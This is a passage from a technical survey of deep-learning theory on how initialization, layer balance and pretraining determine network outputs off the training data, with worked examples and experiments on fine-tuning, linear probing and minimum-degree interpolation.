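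These results are for regression. With logistic loss, the transformed weights also stay in the row space, but $b$ grows without bound, so $b/a^2$ eventually becomes large from any initialization. *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification* (2020) concludes that training for long enough always reaches the feature-learning limit, however large the initial weights. This can take impractically long. For example, if the input $(1, 2)$ has a positive label and $a = 1$, the first weight falls to a tenth of the second only when the output reaches about 206, by which point the loss is below $10^{-89}$.

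### The same transition in other models

Woodworth and colleagues also looked for the transition in models they could not solve exactly. One task was to fill in the missing entries of a 10-by-10 matrix from 60 known ones. The true matrix had rank 1, so each entry was the product of a number for its row and a number for its column. The model was a product $UV^\top$ of two trained matrices with $k$ columns each and random initial entries of standard deviation $a$. When $a^2k$ was much larger than 1, the model's predictions for the 40 unknown entries stayed at their initial values. When $a^2k$ was much smaller than 1, training recovered the true matrix.

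Each unknown entry corresponds to an input coordinate that is zero in all the training data. The diagonal network would leave that entry unchanged at any initialization scale, but in the matrix model the entry shares parameters with known entries in the same row and column. Training on those known entries can therefore change it, and here the change was correct because the true matrix had the simple structure that small initial weights favor.

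In ReLU networks with one input and 10,000 hidden units, small initial weights produced straight segments between the training points, whatever the relative scale of the two layers. Large initial weights produced smooth curves resembling cubic splines, and the shape of these curves depended on the relative scale. Similarly, if the coordinates of a diagonal network start at different values, those values affect the lazy solution but not the small-scale limit.

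On MNIST, a network with 5,000 hidden units had a test error of about 1.4 percent when its initial weights were at most twice the standard size, and about 2.4 percent when they were at least 50 times that size. Training only the output layer gave 2.7 percent. All the fully trained networks classified every training image correctly. In these experiments and in others on CIFAR-10, the standard initialization was close to the edge of the lazy regime. Woodworth and colleagues suggest that this is a good scale for training because smaller weights can make optimization harder. The experiments measured test error on ordinary images, so they don't show how scale affects outputs in off-data directions.

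### Balance between the layers

The squares in $b_j = u_j^2 - v_j^2$ force the input and output weights of each path to be equal. Azulay, Moroshko and colleagues (2021), in *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape*, train them separately. Suppose every path starts with input weight $p$ and output weight $q$, and each coordinate has one positive and one negative path, so the initial function is again zero. The preserved quantity then has the same form, with $p^2 + q^2$ replacing $2a^2$.

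The product $pq$ sets the scale of a path's contribution to the output, but the sum of the squares of $p$ and $q$ determines the regime. Balanced paths with $p = q = 0.1$ have the same product as unbalanced paths with $p = 0.01$ and $q = 1$. In the first example, the balanced network outputs −0.76 at $(2, -1)$, while the unbalanced one outputs −0.05, close to the lazy value of 0. Shrinking the initial weights of only one layer could therefore leave a network in the lazy regime.

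Azulay and colleagues define the *shape* $s$ as the difference between the sizes of the two initial weights divided by the sum of those sizes, and show that $|pq|/(1 - s^2)$ controls the transition. They tested this on sparse regression with 100 examples and 1,000 inputs, of which 5 mattered. As the shape approached 1, test error moved toward its lazy value even at very small scales. Balanced layers gave the best results. At least when the target is sparse, this favors standard initialization schemes that keep layers roughly balanced.

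### When such a quantity exists

In the diagonal network, the final parameters depend on the history of training only through the total $G$. Li and colleagues identify a general condition under which this holds. Suppose we move the parameters along the gradient of one effective weight for a set time, and then along the gradient of another. If the order never affects where the parameters end up, the parameterization is *commuting*. They prove that, under mild technical conditions, gradient descent with very small steps on a commuting parameterization is mirror descent on the effective weights. The mirror descent potential depends on the parameterization and the initial parameters but not on the loss.

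The diagonal network is commuting because each effective weight has its own parameters. The network $a(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2)$ isn't, because its effective weights $aw_1$ and $aw_2$ share $a$. If we start from $a = 1$ and $w = (0, 0)$ and follow the gradient of the first effective weight for one unit of time, then the gradient of the second for another, the effective weights end at $(2.80, 4.32)$. In the opposite order, they end at $(4.32, 2.80)$. Matrix factorization isn't commuting either, and Li and colleagues prove that mirror descent can't describe it in general. The commuting condition may be stricter than a mirror descent description requires, since they prove only that a somewhat weaker condition is necessary.

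Some networks without a mirror-descent description still minimize a known function. Azulay and colleagues derive such a function for a linear network with one hidden unit connected to every input, when the output weight starts at least as large as the input weight vector. They do this by multiplying the training equations by a factor that changes the speed of training but not its path. For several hidden units, they prove that training from vanishingly small weights finds the minimum-norm solution. In the first example, that solution is $(0.4, 0.8)$, with an output of 0 at $(2, -1)$, even though the tangent kernel changes during training. The diagonal network's preference for sparse weights therefore comes from how its units connect to the inputs, not from feature learning alone. For a single ReLU unit trained with squared error, Azulay and colleagues cite a proof by Vardi and Shamir that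 no explicit function of the parameters describes which solution training selects.

Azizan, Lale and Hassibi (2019), in *Stochastic Mirror Descent on Overparameterized Nonlinear Models*, prove an approximate result that covers more networks. If mirror descent on a nonlinear model starts near the set of interpolating solutions, it ends very close to the one with the smallest divergence from the starting point. They argue that models with far more parameters than examples usually meet this condition. The diagonal network with $a = 0.1$ doesn't, because it has to move several times the length of its initial parameter vector to reach a solution.

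They also trained standard networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with several potentials and initializations. Each solution was closer to its own starting point than any of the other solutions were, as measured by the divergence of its own potential. This doesn't show that each was the closest of all interpolating solutions, because the experiments could compare only those that training reached. On CIFAR-10, a potential that discourages large individual weights gave lower test error than ordinary gradient descent, and one that encourages sparse weights gave higher test error. This ranking is the opposite of the one in sparse regression.

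## How layered networks change their outputs in directions the data do not span

A diagonal network has separate parameters for each input coordinate, but in most networks all inputs pass through the same later layers. Fitting the training inputs therefore changes weights that every other input also uses. Two linear layers are enough to show how this changes the output in a direction the data do not span, and we can solve that case exactly.

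### A shared output layer

The network computes $f(x) = v \cdot Bx$. The matrix $B$ turns the input into hidden features, and the vector $v$ combines them into one output. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) prove that training never changes the features $Bx$ of an input orthogonal to the training data. This is the linear case of the frozen first-layer weights. They add that the output for such an input still changes, because training changes $v$.

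Suppose that $B$ starts as the 2-by-2 identity matrix and $v$ as $(1, 1)$. The only training input is $e_1 = (1, 0)$, with target 10, so $e_2 = (0, 1)$ is an off-data direction. The network initially outputs 1 on both inputs. Its tangent kernel is

$$k(x, x') = Bx \cdot Bx' + \|v\|^2\, x \cdot x' .$$

Both terms are zero for $e_1$ and $e_2$ at the start, so the kernel formula predicts that the output at $e_2$ stays at 1.

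Let $b_1$ and $b_2$ be the columns of $B$, which are the features of $e_1$ and $e_2$, and let $r$ be the target minus the current output at $e_1$. With half the squared error as the loss and very small steps, training follows

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = r\, b_1, \qquad \frac{db_1}{dt} = r\, v, \qquad \frac{db_2}{dt} = 0 .$$

The changes in the two layers are linked, because the matrix $vv^\top - BB^\top$ keeps its initial value. Here that value has zeros on the diagonal and ones off it. If training ends at $v = (v_1, v_2)$ and $b_1 = (p, q)$, with $b_2$ still $(0, 1)$, then

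$$v_1^2 = p^2, \qquad v_2^2 = q^2 + 1, \qquad v_1 v_2 = pq + 1 .$$

Both $v_1$ and $p$ start at 1 and stay equal, so the third equation gives $v_2 - q = 1/p$. The second then gives $v_2 + q = p$, and therefore $v_2 = (p + 1/p)/2$ and $q = (p - 1/p)/2$. Fitting the example requires

$$v \cdot b_1 = p^2 + \tfrac{1}{4}\left(p^2 - \frac{1}{p^2}\right) = 10 ,$$

which gives $p \approx 2.83$. The output at $e_2$ is $v \cdot b_2 = v_2 \approx 1.59$.

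| Target at $e_1$ | Kernel formula at $e_2$ | Trained network at $e_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 1 | 3.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.08 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.04 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.59 |
| 100 | 1 | 4.53 |

The output at $e_2$ rises whether the target is above or below the initial output, since $(p + 1/p)/2$ is at least 1 for any positive $p$. For a small change $\delta$ at $e_1$, the rise at $e_2$ is about $\delta^2/18$, so the kernel formula is nearly right for small changes. It is also nearly right for large initial weights. If every nonzero weight starts ten times larger, both outputs start at 100, and raising the output at $e_1$ by 9 raises the output at $e_2$ by only 0.04, compared with 0.59 in the example above.

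### Leaving the initial tangent space

The same calculation works for any differentiable network trained with squared error and very small steps. Let $\phi_t(x_i)$ be the tangent features of training input $x_i$ at time $t$ and $r_i(t)$ the remaining error there. The parameters move along the *current* tangent features:

$$\theta_T - \theta_0 = \sum_i \int_0^T r_i(t)\, \phi_t(x_i)\, dt .$$

Let $P$ be the projection onto the parameter directions orthogonal to all the *initial* tangent features of the training inputs. Since $P\phi_0(x_i) = 0$, we can subtract it inside the integral:

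$$P(\theta_T - \theta_0) = \sum_i \int_0^T r_i(t)\, P\big[\phi_t(x_i) - \phi_0(x_i)\big]\, dt .$$

The parameters' movement outside the initial tangent space is the change in tangent features times the remaining error, summed over training. A lazy network barely leaves that space because its tangent features barely change. In the example, the part of the parameter change outside the space is 9 percent as long as the whole change when the target is 2, and 26 percent as long when the target is 10.

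For outputs, the corresponding formula is

$$f_T(x) - f_0(x) = \sum_i \int_0^T r_i(t)\, k_t(x, x_i)\, dt ,$$

where $k_t$ is the tangent kernel at time $t$. If the initial kernel value between $x$ and every training input is zero, the output at $x$ can move only after the kernel changes. Between $e_1$ and $e_2$, the kernel value is $b_1 \cdot b_2 = q$, which rises from 0 to 1.24 when the target is 10.

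Feature learning makes this leak possible but doesn't guarantee it. If $v$ starts at $(1, 0)$ instead, both $v$ and $b_1$ remain multiples of $(1, 0)$, so they stay orthogonal to $b_2$. Fitting the target of 10 then raises the kernel value at $e_1$ from 2 to 20, but the output at $e_2$ stays at 0.

### Fine-tuning a pretrained network

Kumar and colleagues used the two-layer model to study transfer. In their setup, $B$ comes from pretraining and $v$ is a new output layer, or *head*, for the new task. *Linear probing* trains only the head, while full fine-tuning trains both layers.

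Probing and fine-tuning give different results on the small network $a(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2)$. Suppose pretraining gives $w = (1, 1)$, the correct function for the new task is $4x_1 + 4x_2$, and the only example is $(1, 0)$ with target 4. Probing raises $a$ to 4, so the output at $(0, 1)$ is 4, which is correct. Fine-tuning from $a = 1$ raises the output there only to 2, as in the earlier comparison with the linearized network, because $a$ and $w_1$ each rise to 2 while $w_2$ stays at 1. Kumar and colleagues call this *feature distortion*. Training rescales the features of the training inputs and the head adapts to the rescaled features, but the off-data features keep their old scale.

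Probing is better here because the pretrained features are right. But with $w = (1, -1)$, probing would output −4 at $(0, 1)$ and fine-tuning would output −2, so fine-tuning would be closer to the correct value of 4.

The general theorem covers linear networks with $k$ pretrained features and more than $k$ off-data dimensions. To be right off the data, where the features are fixed, the head has to approach the correct head $v_\star$. But the conserved matrix forces the features of training inputs to change along with the head, and that causes errors within the span of the data. If the pretrained features are perfect, the expected squared error $E$ on the new test distribution satisfies, at every moment of fine-tuning,

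$$\sqrt{E} \;\ge\; \sqrt{s}\;\frac{\cos\theta}{\sqrt{k}}\;\frac{\min(\varphi,\; \varphi^2/\|w_\star\|)}{(1 + \|w_\star\|)^2}, \qquad \varphi^2 = \big|(v_0 \cdot v_\star)^2 - \|v_\star\|^4\big| .$$

Here $s$ measures how much test inputs vary in the direction where they vary least, and $\theta$ is the largest angle between the features and the off-data directions. The vector $w_\star$ is the correct overall weight vector, and $\varphi$ measures how far the initial head $v_0$ is from the correct one. The bound holds throughout training, so early stopping can't remove the error. Probing would reach zero error under mild conditions.

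The guaranteed error can be tiny, though. With 100 features, $\cos\theta = 0.5$, $s = 1$, a correct weight vector of length 1 and a head that starts at zero, the lower bound on the squared error is about 0.00016, while always predicting zero can give an error as low as 1. The theorem proves that fine-tuning leaves some error, but experiments are needed to determine whether that error is large enough to matter.

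The bound also suggests making $\varphi$ small by probing first and then fine-tuning from the probed head. In the small network, probing already fits the example, so fine-tuning has no error left to correct and the output at $(0, 1)$ stays at 4. Kumar and colleagues prove the same for perfect features in general, but they have no such guarantee for imperfect ones.

### The 2022 experiments

Kumar and colleagues tested these predictions on pretrained image classifiers, mostly ResNet-50 networks. They trained the classifiers further on six datasets and tested them on ten others whose images differed from the training images. The table gives accuracy in percent on these shifted test sets.

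| Training → test images | Fine-tuning | Probing | Probing, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet: sketches → photos, clip art and paintings | 55.5 | 79.7 | 80.7 |
| CIFAR-10 → STL | 82.4 | 85.1 | 90.7 |
| Living-17: some kinds of an animal → other kinds | 77.8 | 82.2 | 82.6 |
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-10.1, a close replica | 92.3 | 82.7 | 93.5 |
| Average over all ten test sets | 59.3 | 66.2 | 68.9 |

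On unshifted images, average accuracy across the six training datasets was 85.1 percent for fine-tuning, 82.9 for probing and 85.7 for the two-step method. Fine-tuning beat probing on only two of the shifted sets, both close replications of the training data. It also beat probing on Living-17, by 71 percent to 66, when it started from a pretrained network with worse features. Both exceptions fit the theory. So does the fact that fine-tuning still trailed probing, by 61.3 percent to 67.1, when the stopping point and learning rate were chosen by accuracy on the shifted images.

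Their measurements of the features support the mechanism less directly. On Living-17, fine-tuning moved the features of images from the training distribution by 0.0188 on average and those of shifted images by 0.0167. The shifted features moved less, as predicted, but only slightly, whereas under the lemma the features of inputs orthogonal to the training data don't move at all. The lemma doesn't strictly apply here, because the network isn't linear and photographs of brown bears are not orthogonal to photographs of black bears. Starting from a probed head gives stronger evidence, because it reduced both movements to about 0.001 and raised accuracy on most of the shifted sets.

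### When the initial function vanishes

As in diagonal networks, the initial weights can determine which solution training reaches even when the initial function is zero. For example, the earlier network $a(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2)$ can start with $a = 0$ and $w = (s, s)$ and be trained to output 4 at $(1, 0)$. The kernel formula then predicts an output of 4 at $(0, 1)$ for every positive $s$.

| Initial size $s$ of the first-layer weights | Trained output at (0, 1) |
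|---|---|
| 10 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 1.88 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 |
| approaching 0 | 0 |

All these networks start from the same function but differ in the balance between their layers, $a^2 - w_1^2$, which stays at $-s^2$ throughout training. When the first layer starts large, the head does nearly all the fitting, and the result is the same as probing. When it starts small, $w_1$ grows to almost 2 but $w_2$ stays tiny. Feature learning then makes the output at $(0, 1)$ change less than the kernel formula predicts, because the initial kernel already links the two inputs.

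Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024), in *From Lazy to Rich*, exactly solve the training of two-layer linear networks with many outputs. They assume that $W_2^\top W_2 - W_1 W_1^\top$ starts as a multiple $\lambda$ of the identity matrix, where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the two layers' weights, and prove that training preserves this value. Very wide networks with a standard random initialization approach this condition. The solution also assumes that inputs vary equally in every direction, so the data span every direction. It is still useful here because it shows exactly how the tangent kernel changes, and the kernel drives the change in outputs in directions the data do not span.

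In ReLU networks, the initial directions of the hidden units matter as well. Town, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data*, study networks with one hidden layer, training inputs that are orthogonal to one another, and initial weights that shrink towards zero. They prove that such a network learns in jumps. For most of training, the units that have not yet grown stay near zero. At each jump, one of them suddenly grows and fits every example not yet fitted that it was active on at initialization and whose target has the same sign as its output weight. The unit whose examples have the strongest combined targets grows first, and later jumps also depend on how much each remaining unit has already grown. One can therefore compute the sequence of jumps from the initial weights and the data without training the network.

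Suppose the training inputs are the three coordinate directions, with targets 3, 2 and 1, and two hidden units have positive output weights. If one unit starts active on the first two examples and the other on the last two, training ends at

$$\max(3x_1 + 2x_2,\, 0) + \max(x_3,\, 0) .$$

If the first unit instead starts active on the first example only, training ends at

$$\max(3x_1,\, 0) + \max(2x_2 + x_3,\, 0) .$$

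Both functions fit all three examples, and both networks start from an initial function that approaches zero in the limit. But at $(1, -1, 0)$, the first outputs 1 and the second outputs 3. This input lies in the span of the training data, so the initialization of a nonlinear network can determine outputs within the span too. In a fourth direction absent from the data, both networks would output zero, because their frozen first-layer weights shrink to zero with the initial scale.

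Town and colleagues also measure how far these solutions are from the one with the smallest parameter norm. Half the squared norm is 4.61 for the first function and 5.24 for the second, while a single unit active on all three examples would give 3.74. They prove that, with high probability, the solution's squared norm is within a constant factor of the minimum if the targets are of comparable size. The number of units needed to fit $n$ examples this way grows only as $\log n$, but the number needed to reach the minimum itself is exponential in $n$. The proof relies heavily on the inputs being orthogonal, because fitting one example then barely affects the others.

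### Autoencoders that keep or lose the data

In *A Prism Hierarchy of Learning Regimes in Large Linear Autoencoders* (2026), Golikov, Gusev and Yarotsky analyze a network that reconstructs its input as $U^\top U x$, using the same weights $U$ in both layers. Let $n$ be the number of hidden units and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the initial weights. If $n$ is much larger than the input dimension, the initial network multiplies every input by about $\rho = n\sigma^2$. Training moves this multiplier to 1 in directions where the data vary and leaves it at $\rho$ elsewhere.

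With $\rho = 0.1$, for example, the network learns to reproduce its data but shrinks an off-data input to a tenth of its size. This matches "initial function plus correction" exactly, although the multiplier along the data grows tenfold. Wide random layers give orthogonal inputs almost orthogonal features, so they have no overlap through which the output could leak, as in the example with $v = (1, 0)$. The average error on new inputs, which vary equally in all directions, can't fall below $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - \rho)^2$ times the fraction of directions without data. Only $\rho = 1$, where the network starts as the identity function, removes this limit.

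An autoencoder with few hidden units behaves differently. What matters now is $\kappa$, the initial squared length of each unit's weight vector. If $\kappa$ is at most 2, the units turn towards the directions in which the data vary most, as a good compression requires. If $\kappa$ is larger, each unit at first overshoots its reconstruction target. It can reduce the error by shrinking or by turning away from the data, and it does both. Golikov and colleagues prove that units turn into the null space and stay there if

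$$\kappa > 2 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{\kappa^2}{\kappa - 1}\, w_0^2 > 4 ,$$

where $w_0$ is the fraction of directions without data. With four times as many input coordinates as random training examples, $w_0$ is 0.75 and the threshold is $\kappa \approx 5.9$. Beyond it, the network never fits its training data, because units in the null space receive no gradient.

In this network, the first-layer weights can change in the null space even though the training inputs have no component there, because the same weights also produce the output. Experiments on CIFAR-10 images agreed well with the predictions. However, the theorems apply to very large networks over a fixed training time, and finite networks near the threshold eventually deviated from the predictions.

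### What pretraining leaves behind

A pretrained network can also start a new task from the zero function and still carry over what it has learned. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* works this out for diagonal networks. After pretraining, the authors combine each coordinate's positive and negative first-layer weights so that the two paths cancel, then reset the output weights to a chosen value. If that value is zero, fine-tuning minimizes the same measure of distance as in the previous section, but with a separate scale for each coordinate:

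$$2a_j^2 = c\,(1 + \lambda)\left(1 + \sqrt{1 + (\beta_j/c)^2}\right).$$

Here $\beta_j$ is the effective weight learned in pretraining, and $c$ is the sum of the squares of a path's two weights before pretraining. The relative scale $\lambda$ is the square of the first-layer weight minus the square of the second-layer weight, divided by $c$. A coordinate that mattered in pretraining has a larger scale, which makes it easier to reuse.

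We can fine-tune on the previous section's example, input $(1, 2)$ with target 2, using $c = 0.02$.

| Pretrained weights | Relative scale λ | Fine-tuned weights | Output at (2, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | (0.13, 0.93) | −0.67 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | (1.56, 0.22) | 2.89 |
| (1, 0) | −0.9 | (0.86, 0.57) | 1.15 |

Pretraining on the first coordinate changes the output in the off-data direction by more than 3, although fine-tuning starts from the zero function in every row. The last two rows also have the same pretrained function and differ only in how the weights were split between the layers before pretraining. Knowing every output of a pretrained model therefore wouldn't be enough to predict the result of fine-tuning it.

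This theory refines the choice between probing and fine-tuning, because a network can reuse old features and still select among them. The setting that most strongly prefers pretrained coordinates penalizes squared weights, which doesn't favor sparse solutions, but the setting that fully prefers sparse solutions ignores pretraining. Intermediate settings partly combine the two preferences and do best when the new task needs only some of the old features. If pretraining had too little data to learn its task well, a smaller first layer can help even when the two tasks use the same features, because it leaves more room to correct those features.

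The accompanying experiments pretrained a ResNet on 98 of CIFAR-100's classes and fine-tuned it on the other two, with 50 random splits. Shrinking the earlier layers' initial weights improved accuracy after fine-tuning, and enlarging all the initial weights reduced it. The individual scales didn't always rank in a consistent order, and the experiments didn't control how many features the tasks shared, so they are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for the formula.

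A new task may also need a feature that the network did not learn in pretraining. Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, consider a target made of $m + 1$ ReLU units, $m$ of which the network already has. The network's one spare unit starts with a tiny weight vector in a random direction. They train the output layer so much faster than the hidden layer that the output weights always fit the data as well as the current features allow. Each hidden unit's weight vector then keeps its length and can only turn, at a speed inversely proportional to its squared length. The spare unit therefore turns towards the missing feature while the pretrained units hardly move.

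This requires a number of examples proportional to the input dimension and independent of $m$. Training from random weights on the same number of examples fails to recover the target. The proof assumes Gaussian inputs, orthogonal features and perfect pretraining of the first $m$ units.

In this setting, probing and then fine-tuning does not reach zero test error, which Boursier and Flammarion confirm in a small experiment. Because a feature is missing, probing gives the others too much weight. With ten learned features and unlimited data, it would set each output weight to about 1.08 instead of the correct 1. In 2022, the two-step method worked well on tasks where the pretrained features were nearly sufficient, but it is less suitable when the task requires a new feature.

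### Drift under noisy labels

In the cases so far, the weights stop moving once the network fits its data. If the labels contain fresh random noise at every step, the weights keep moving, and in a nonlinear model they can drift along the set of zero-loss solutions.

In a linear model, the noise makes the weights fluctuate around the solution, but their null-space component still stays fixed. The network $a(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2)$ behaves differently. When it trains on $(1, 0)$ with step size $\eta$ and the error on the noisy label is $r$, one step changes $a$ by $\eta r w_1$ and $w_1$ by $\eta r a$. Multiplying out gives

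$$a_{\text{new}}^2 - w_{1,\text{new}}^2 = (1 - \eta^2 r^2)\,(a^2 - w_1^2) .$$

Without noise, $r$ soon goes to zero and the difference between the layers settles at a nonzero value. With noise, $r$ keeps fluctuating, so small enough steps gradually shrink the difference to zero. The weights drift towards $a = w_1$, which has the smallest tangent features on the training input of all the solutions that fit it.

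This drift can undo the advantage of probing first. In the earlier example, probing ended at $a = 4$ and $w = (1, 1)$, which gives the correct output of 4 at $(0, 1)$. If fine-tuning continues from there with label noise, $a$ and $w_1$ both drift to about 2 while $w_2$ stays at 1, so the output at $(0, 1)$ falls to about 2. With a step size of 0.01 and noise of standard deviation 1, the difference $a^2 - w_1^2$ halves roughly every 6,000 to 7,000 steps. The average output on the training input stays close to 4 throughout, so checking the model on the training data would not reveal the change.

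## Measuring what initialization still decides after training

The exact results so far cover small networks and networks with special structure. For an ordinary network, we can measure how much its behavior off the data depends on the initialization by retraining it from different random weights and comparing how the trained networks behave there.

### Comparing networks trained from different seeds

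The comparison uses several copies of a network that differ only in the random seed for their initial weights. All copies train on the same examples, in the same order and with the same settings, and the training data exclude a chosen region of the input space. At each input in that region, we measure how much the trained outputs vary between seeds and how strongly they correlate with the initial outputs.

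The correlation between initial and trained outputs should be computed across seeds at a fixed input. Within a single network, the two can be correlated across inputs just because they come from the same architecture. Comparing each trained network with a different seed's initial function measures how much of the similarity comes from the architecture.

For a lazy network, the kernel formula gives the expected correlation between initial and trained outputs. In the Gaussian-process example with one training point at 0, training reduces the variance between seeds at input 1 from 1 to 0.63, and the trained outputs there have a correlation of $\sqrt{0.63}$, or about 0.80, with the initial outputs. At input 3, the correlation is almost 1. All the disagreement between seeds at input 1 comes from $f_0$, but the correlation is below 1 because the trained output also depends on the value of $f_0$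 at the training point. A stricter test is to compute the leftover that the kernel formula predicts for each seed and correlate the trained outputs with it.

Disagreement between seeds doesn't prove that the initial function survived training, because the starting weights can decide the outcome even when $f_0$ is zero, as in the previous section. For example, the network $a(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2)$ can start with $a = 0$, $w_1 = 1$, and $w_2$ set by the seed to 1 or −1. After training on $(1, 0)$ with target 4, its output at $(0, 1)$ is 1.88 if $w_2$ started at 1 and −1.88 if it started at −1.

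| Trained outputs across seeds | Correlation with initial outputs | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| differ | high | part of the initial function survived |
| differ | near zero | the starting weights led training to different solutions |
| agree | uninformative | the data and architecture fix the output, or all seeds share the part that survived |

The last possibility matters in fine-tuning, where all runs usually start from the same pretrained model. They may agree on a prompt only because each has kept the pretrained model's answer. Detecting this requires fine-tuning several models pretrained from different seeds.

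The order of the training examples needs a separate control. It doesn't change the final solution in linear least squares with small steps, but it can in a network that learns features. Training from the same initial weights and varying only the order shows how much disagreement the order alone causes.

Comparing accuracies instead of outputs adds another source of variation, the choice of test examples. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tuning runs for each of two sizes of the language model BERT. The smaller model's test error had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points between runs, but an estimated 0.21 if the test set were unlimited. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08. Most of the smaller model's variation therefore came from its finite test set, while most of the larger model's came from real differences between runs.

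### One hundred fine-tuned models

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. On new sentence pairs from the same source as the training data, all 100 models scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent. On average, two models gave the same label to 93.1 percent of the pairs.

They then tested the models on sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to answer "yes" whenever the first sentence contains every word of the second. It fails on "the doctor visited the lawyer", which doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs that swap subject and object like this, accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 percent across models, where guessing would give 50. On all the pairs where this shortcut fails, accuracy ranged from 5 to 55 percent. The models were reasonably consistent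 on the other five main categories of pairs, so they disagreed strongly on only some kinds of unfamiliar input.

These runs differed both in the random initial weights of the small classifier on top of BERT and in the order of the training examples. The experiment shows that models with equal test scores can still differ greatly, but we can't tell from it how much of the difference comes from initialization.

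*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later analysis of the same models, which found that those that handled word overlap well and those that failed lie in separate basins of the loss, with higher loss between them. A linearized model with a convex loss can't have separate basins, because the loss on the line between two solutions never exceeds the higher of their two losses. If all 100 models had stayed lazy around the shared pretrained weights, this split shouldn't have appeared. The split suggests that the models differ because training led them to different solutions, rather than because they kept different parts of their initial functions.

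### The lowest-degree function that fits

Comparing seeds shows whether initialization matters in an unseen region, but not what the networks compute there. In *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) study what networks compute in such regions when the inputs are made of bits with values 1 and −1. The training data cover one part of the domain completely and leave out the rest.

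Any function of such bits is a weighted sum of products of bits. The degree of a product is the number of bits in it, so $x_1$ has degree 1 and $x_0x_1$ has degree 2. If $x_0 = 1$ on every training input, these two products are equal there, so a model that has to output $x_1$ can use any $c_1x_1 + c_2x_0x_1$ with $c_1 + c_2 = 1$.

Suppose a kernel has eigenvalue 0.2 for $x_1$ and 0.02 for $x_0x_1$. Starting from zero, training minimizes the kernel norm, which here means minimizing

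$$\frac{c_1^2}{0.2} + \frac{c_2^2}{0.02} .$$

The solution divides the weight in proportion to the eigenvalues, so $c_1 = 0.91$ and $c_2 = 0.09$. At the unseen input $x_0 = -1$, $x_1 = 1$, the model outputs $0.91 - 0.09 = 0.82$. It has mostly learned the lower-degree function, which outputs 1 there.

Abbe and colleagues prove a general version for random-feature models, which have a random, untrained first layer. With $d$ input bits and a suitable activation function, the eigenvalue of a degree-$k$ product shrinks as $1/d^k$. The share of the higher-degree product in our example would therefore shrink as $1/d$. If the target depends on only a fixed number of bits, a model that starts from zero learns the *minimum-degree interpolator* in the limit of many features and then many input bits. This is the function that fits the data with the smallest squared weight on the highest-degree products,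 then on the next highest, and so on.

The model's output at the unseen input depends on the activation function. If each unit squares its input, $x_1$ and $x_0x_1$ have equal eigenvalues, so the model splits the weight evenly between them and outputs 0 at the unseen input.

The theorem also assumes that the model starts from the zero function. If our kernel model starts from $0.5\,x_0x_1$, the error on the training input $x_0 = x_1 = 1$ is 0.5, and the correction adds 0.45 to $c_1$ and 0.05 to $c_2$. The trained function is then about $0.45x_1 + 0.55x_0x_1$, which outputs −0.09 at the unseen input, compared with 0.82 when training starts from zero. If the initial function is a random draw with the kernel as its covariance, the trained output at the unseen input has a standard deviation of 0.27 across seeds and a correlation of 0.57 with its initial value.

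Abbe and colleagues trained a random-feature model and a Transformer, the architecture behind most language models, on three tasks with 15 input bits.

| Target | Missing from training | Lowest-degree function that fits |
|---|---|---|
| $x_0x_1 - 1.25x_1x_2 + 1.5x_2x_0$ | $x_0x_1x_2 = -1$ | $x_2 - 1.25x_0 + 1.5x_1$ |
| $x_0x_1$ | $x_0 = x_1 = -1$ | $x_0 + x_1 - 1$ |
| sum of all 15 products of three neighboring bits, arranged in a circle | $x_0 = x_1 = x_2 = -1$ | the same sum with $x_0x_1x_2$ replaced by a degree-2 function |

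Both models came very close to the functions in the last column, so in the first task they gave roughly the negative of the right answer throughout the unseen region. In the second, the lowest-degree function outputs −3 where the target is 1. The third target treats all positions alike, but the models learned a function that treats the first three bits differently.

These results are averages over 10 runs. Averaging would largely cancel any mean-zero random component that survived training, so the results show what the models learn on average rather than how much they vary between seeds. Abbe and colleagues found the same preference in a network with four hidden layers and in a two-layer network that learns features, though it was weaker and the models sometimes put more weight on high-degree products.

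A low-degree interpolator can still make very large errors outside its training data. Suppose the target is the product of all 15 bits and each training input contains at most six −1s. By a theorem of Abbe and colleagues, the minimum-degree interpolator has a mean squared error above 9 million, even though every correct output is 1 or −1.

### A bit that never changes

Unlike an input that is always 0, an input that is always 1 has weights that receive gradients. Abbe and colleagues observe that, in a linear network with biases, its first-layer weights have the same gradient as the first layer's biases. The difference between those weights and biases therefore keeps its initial value throughout training.

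This leaves open how the model divides a constant output between the input's weight and a bias. In the linear model $b + wx_0$, suppose $x_0$ is always 1 in training and the target is 1. If $b$ and $w$ start at 0, both reach 0.5, so the model outputs 0 when $x_0$ changes to −1. The split changes if $w$ is replaced with a product $uv$, as in a diagonal network. When $u$ and $v$ both start at 0.1 and $b$ at 0, the product at first grows much more slowly than the bias. Training ends with $b = 0.935$ and $uv = 0.065$, and the output at $x_0 = -1$ is 0.87. If $u$ and $v$ start at 0.01 instead, that output is 0.999.

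Small initial weights therefore make the model ignore the unchanging bit. Abbe and colleagues prove this for diagonal linear networks with a bias and, under a condition on the relative sizes of the layers, for two-layer linear networks. If the correct function depends on the bit, ignoring it is a mistake that further training on the same data cannot correct.

### Where the lowest-degree rule fails

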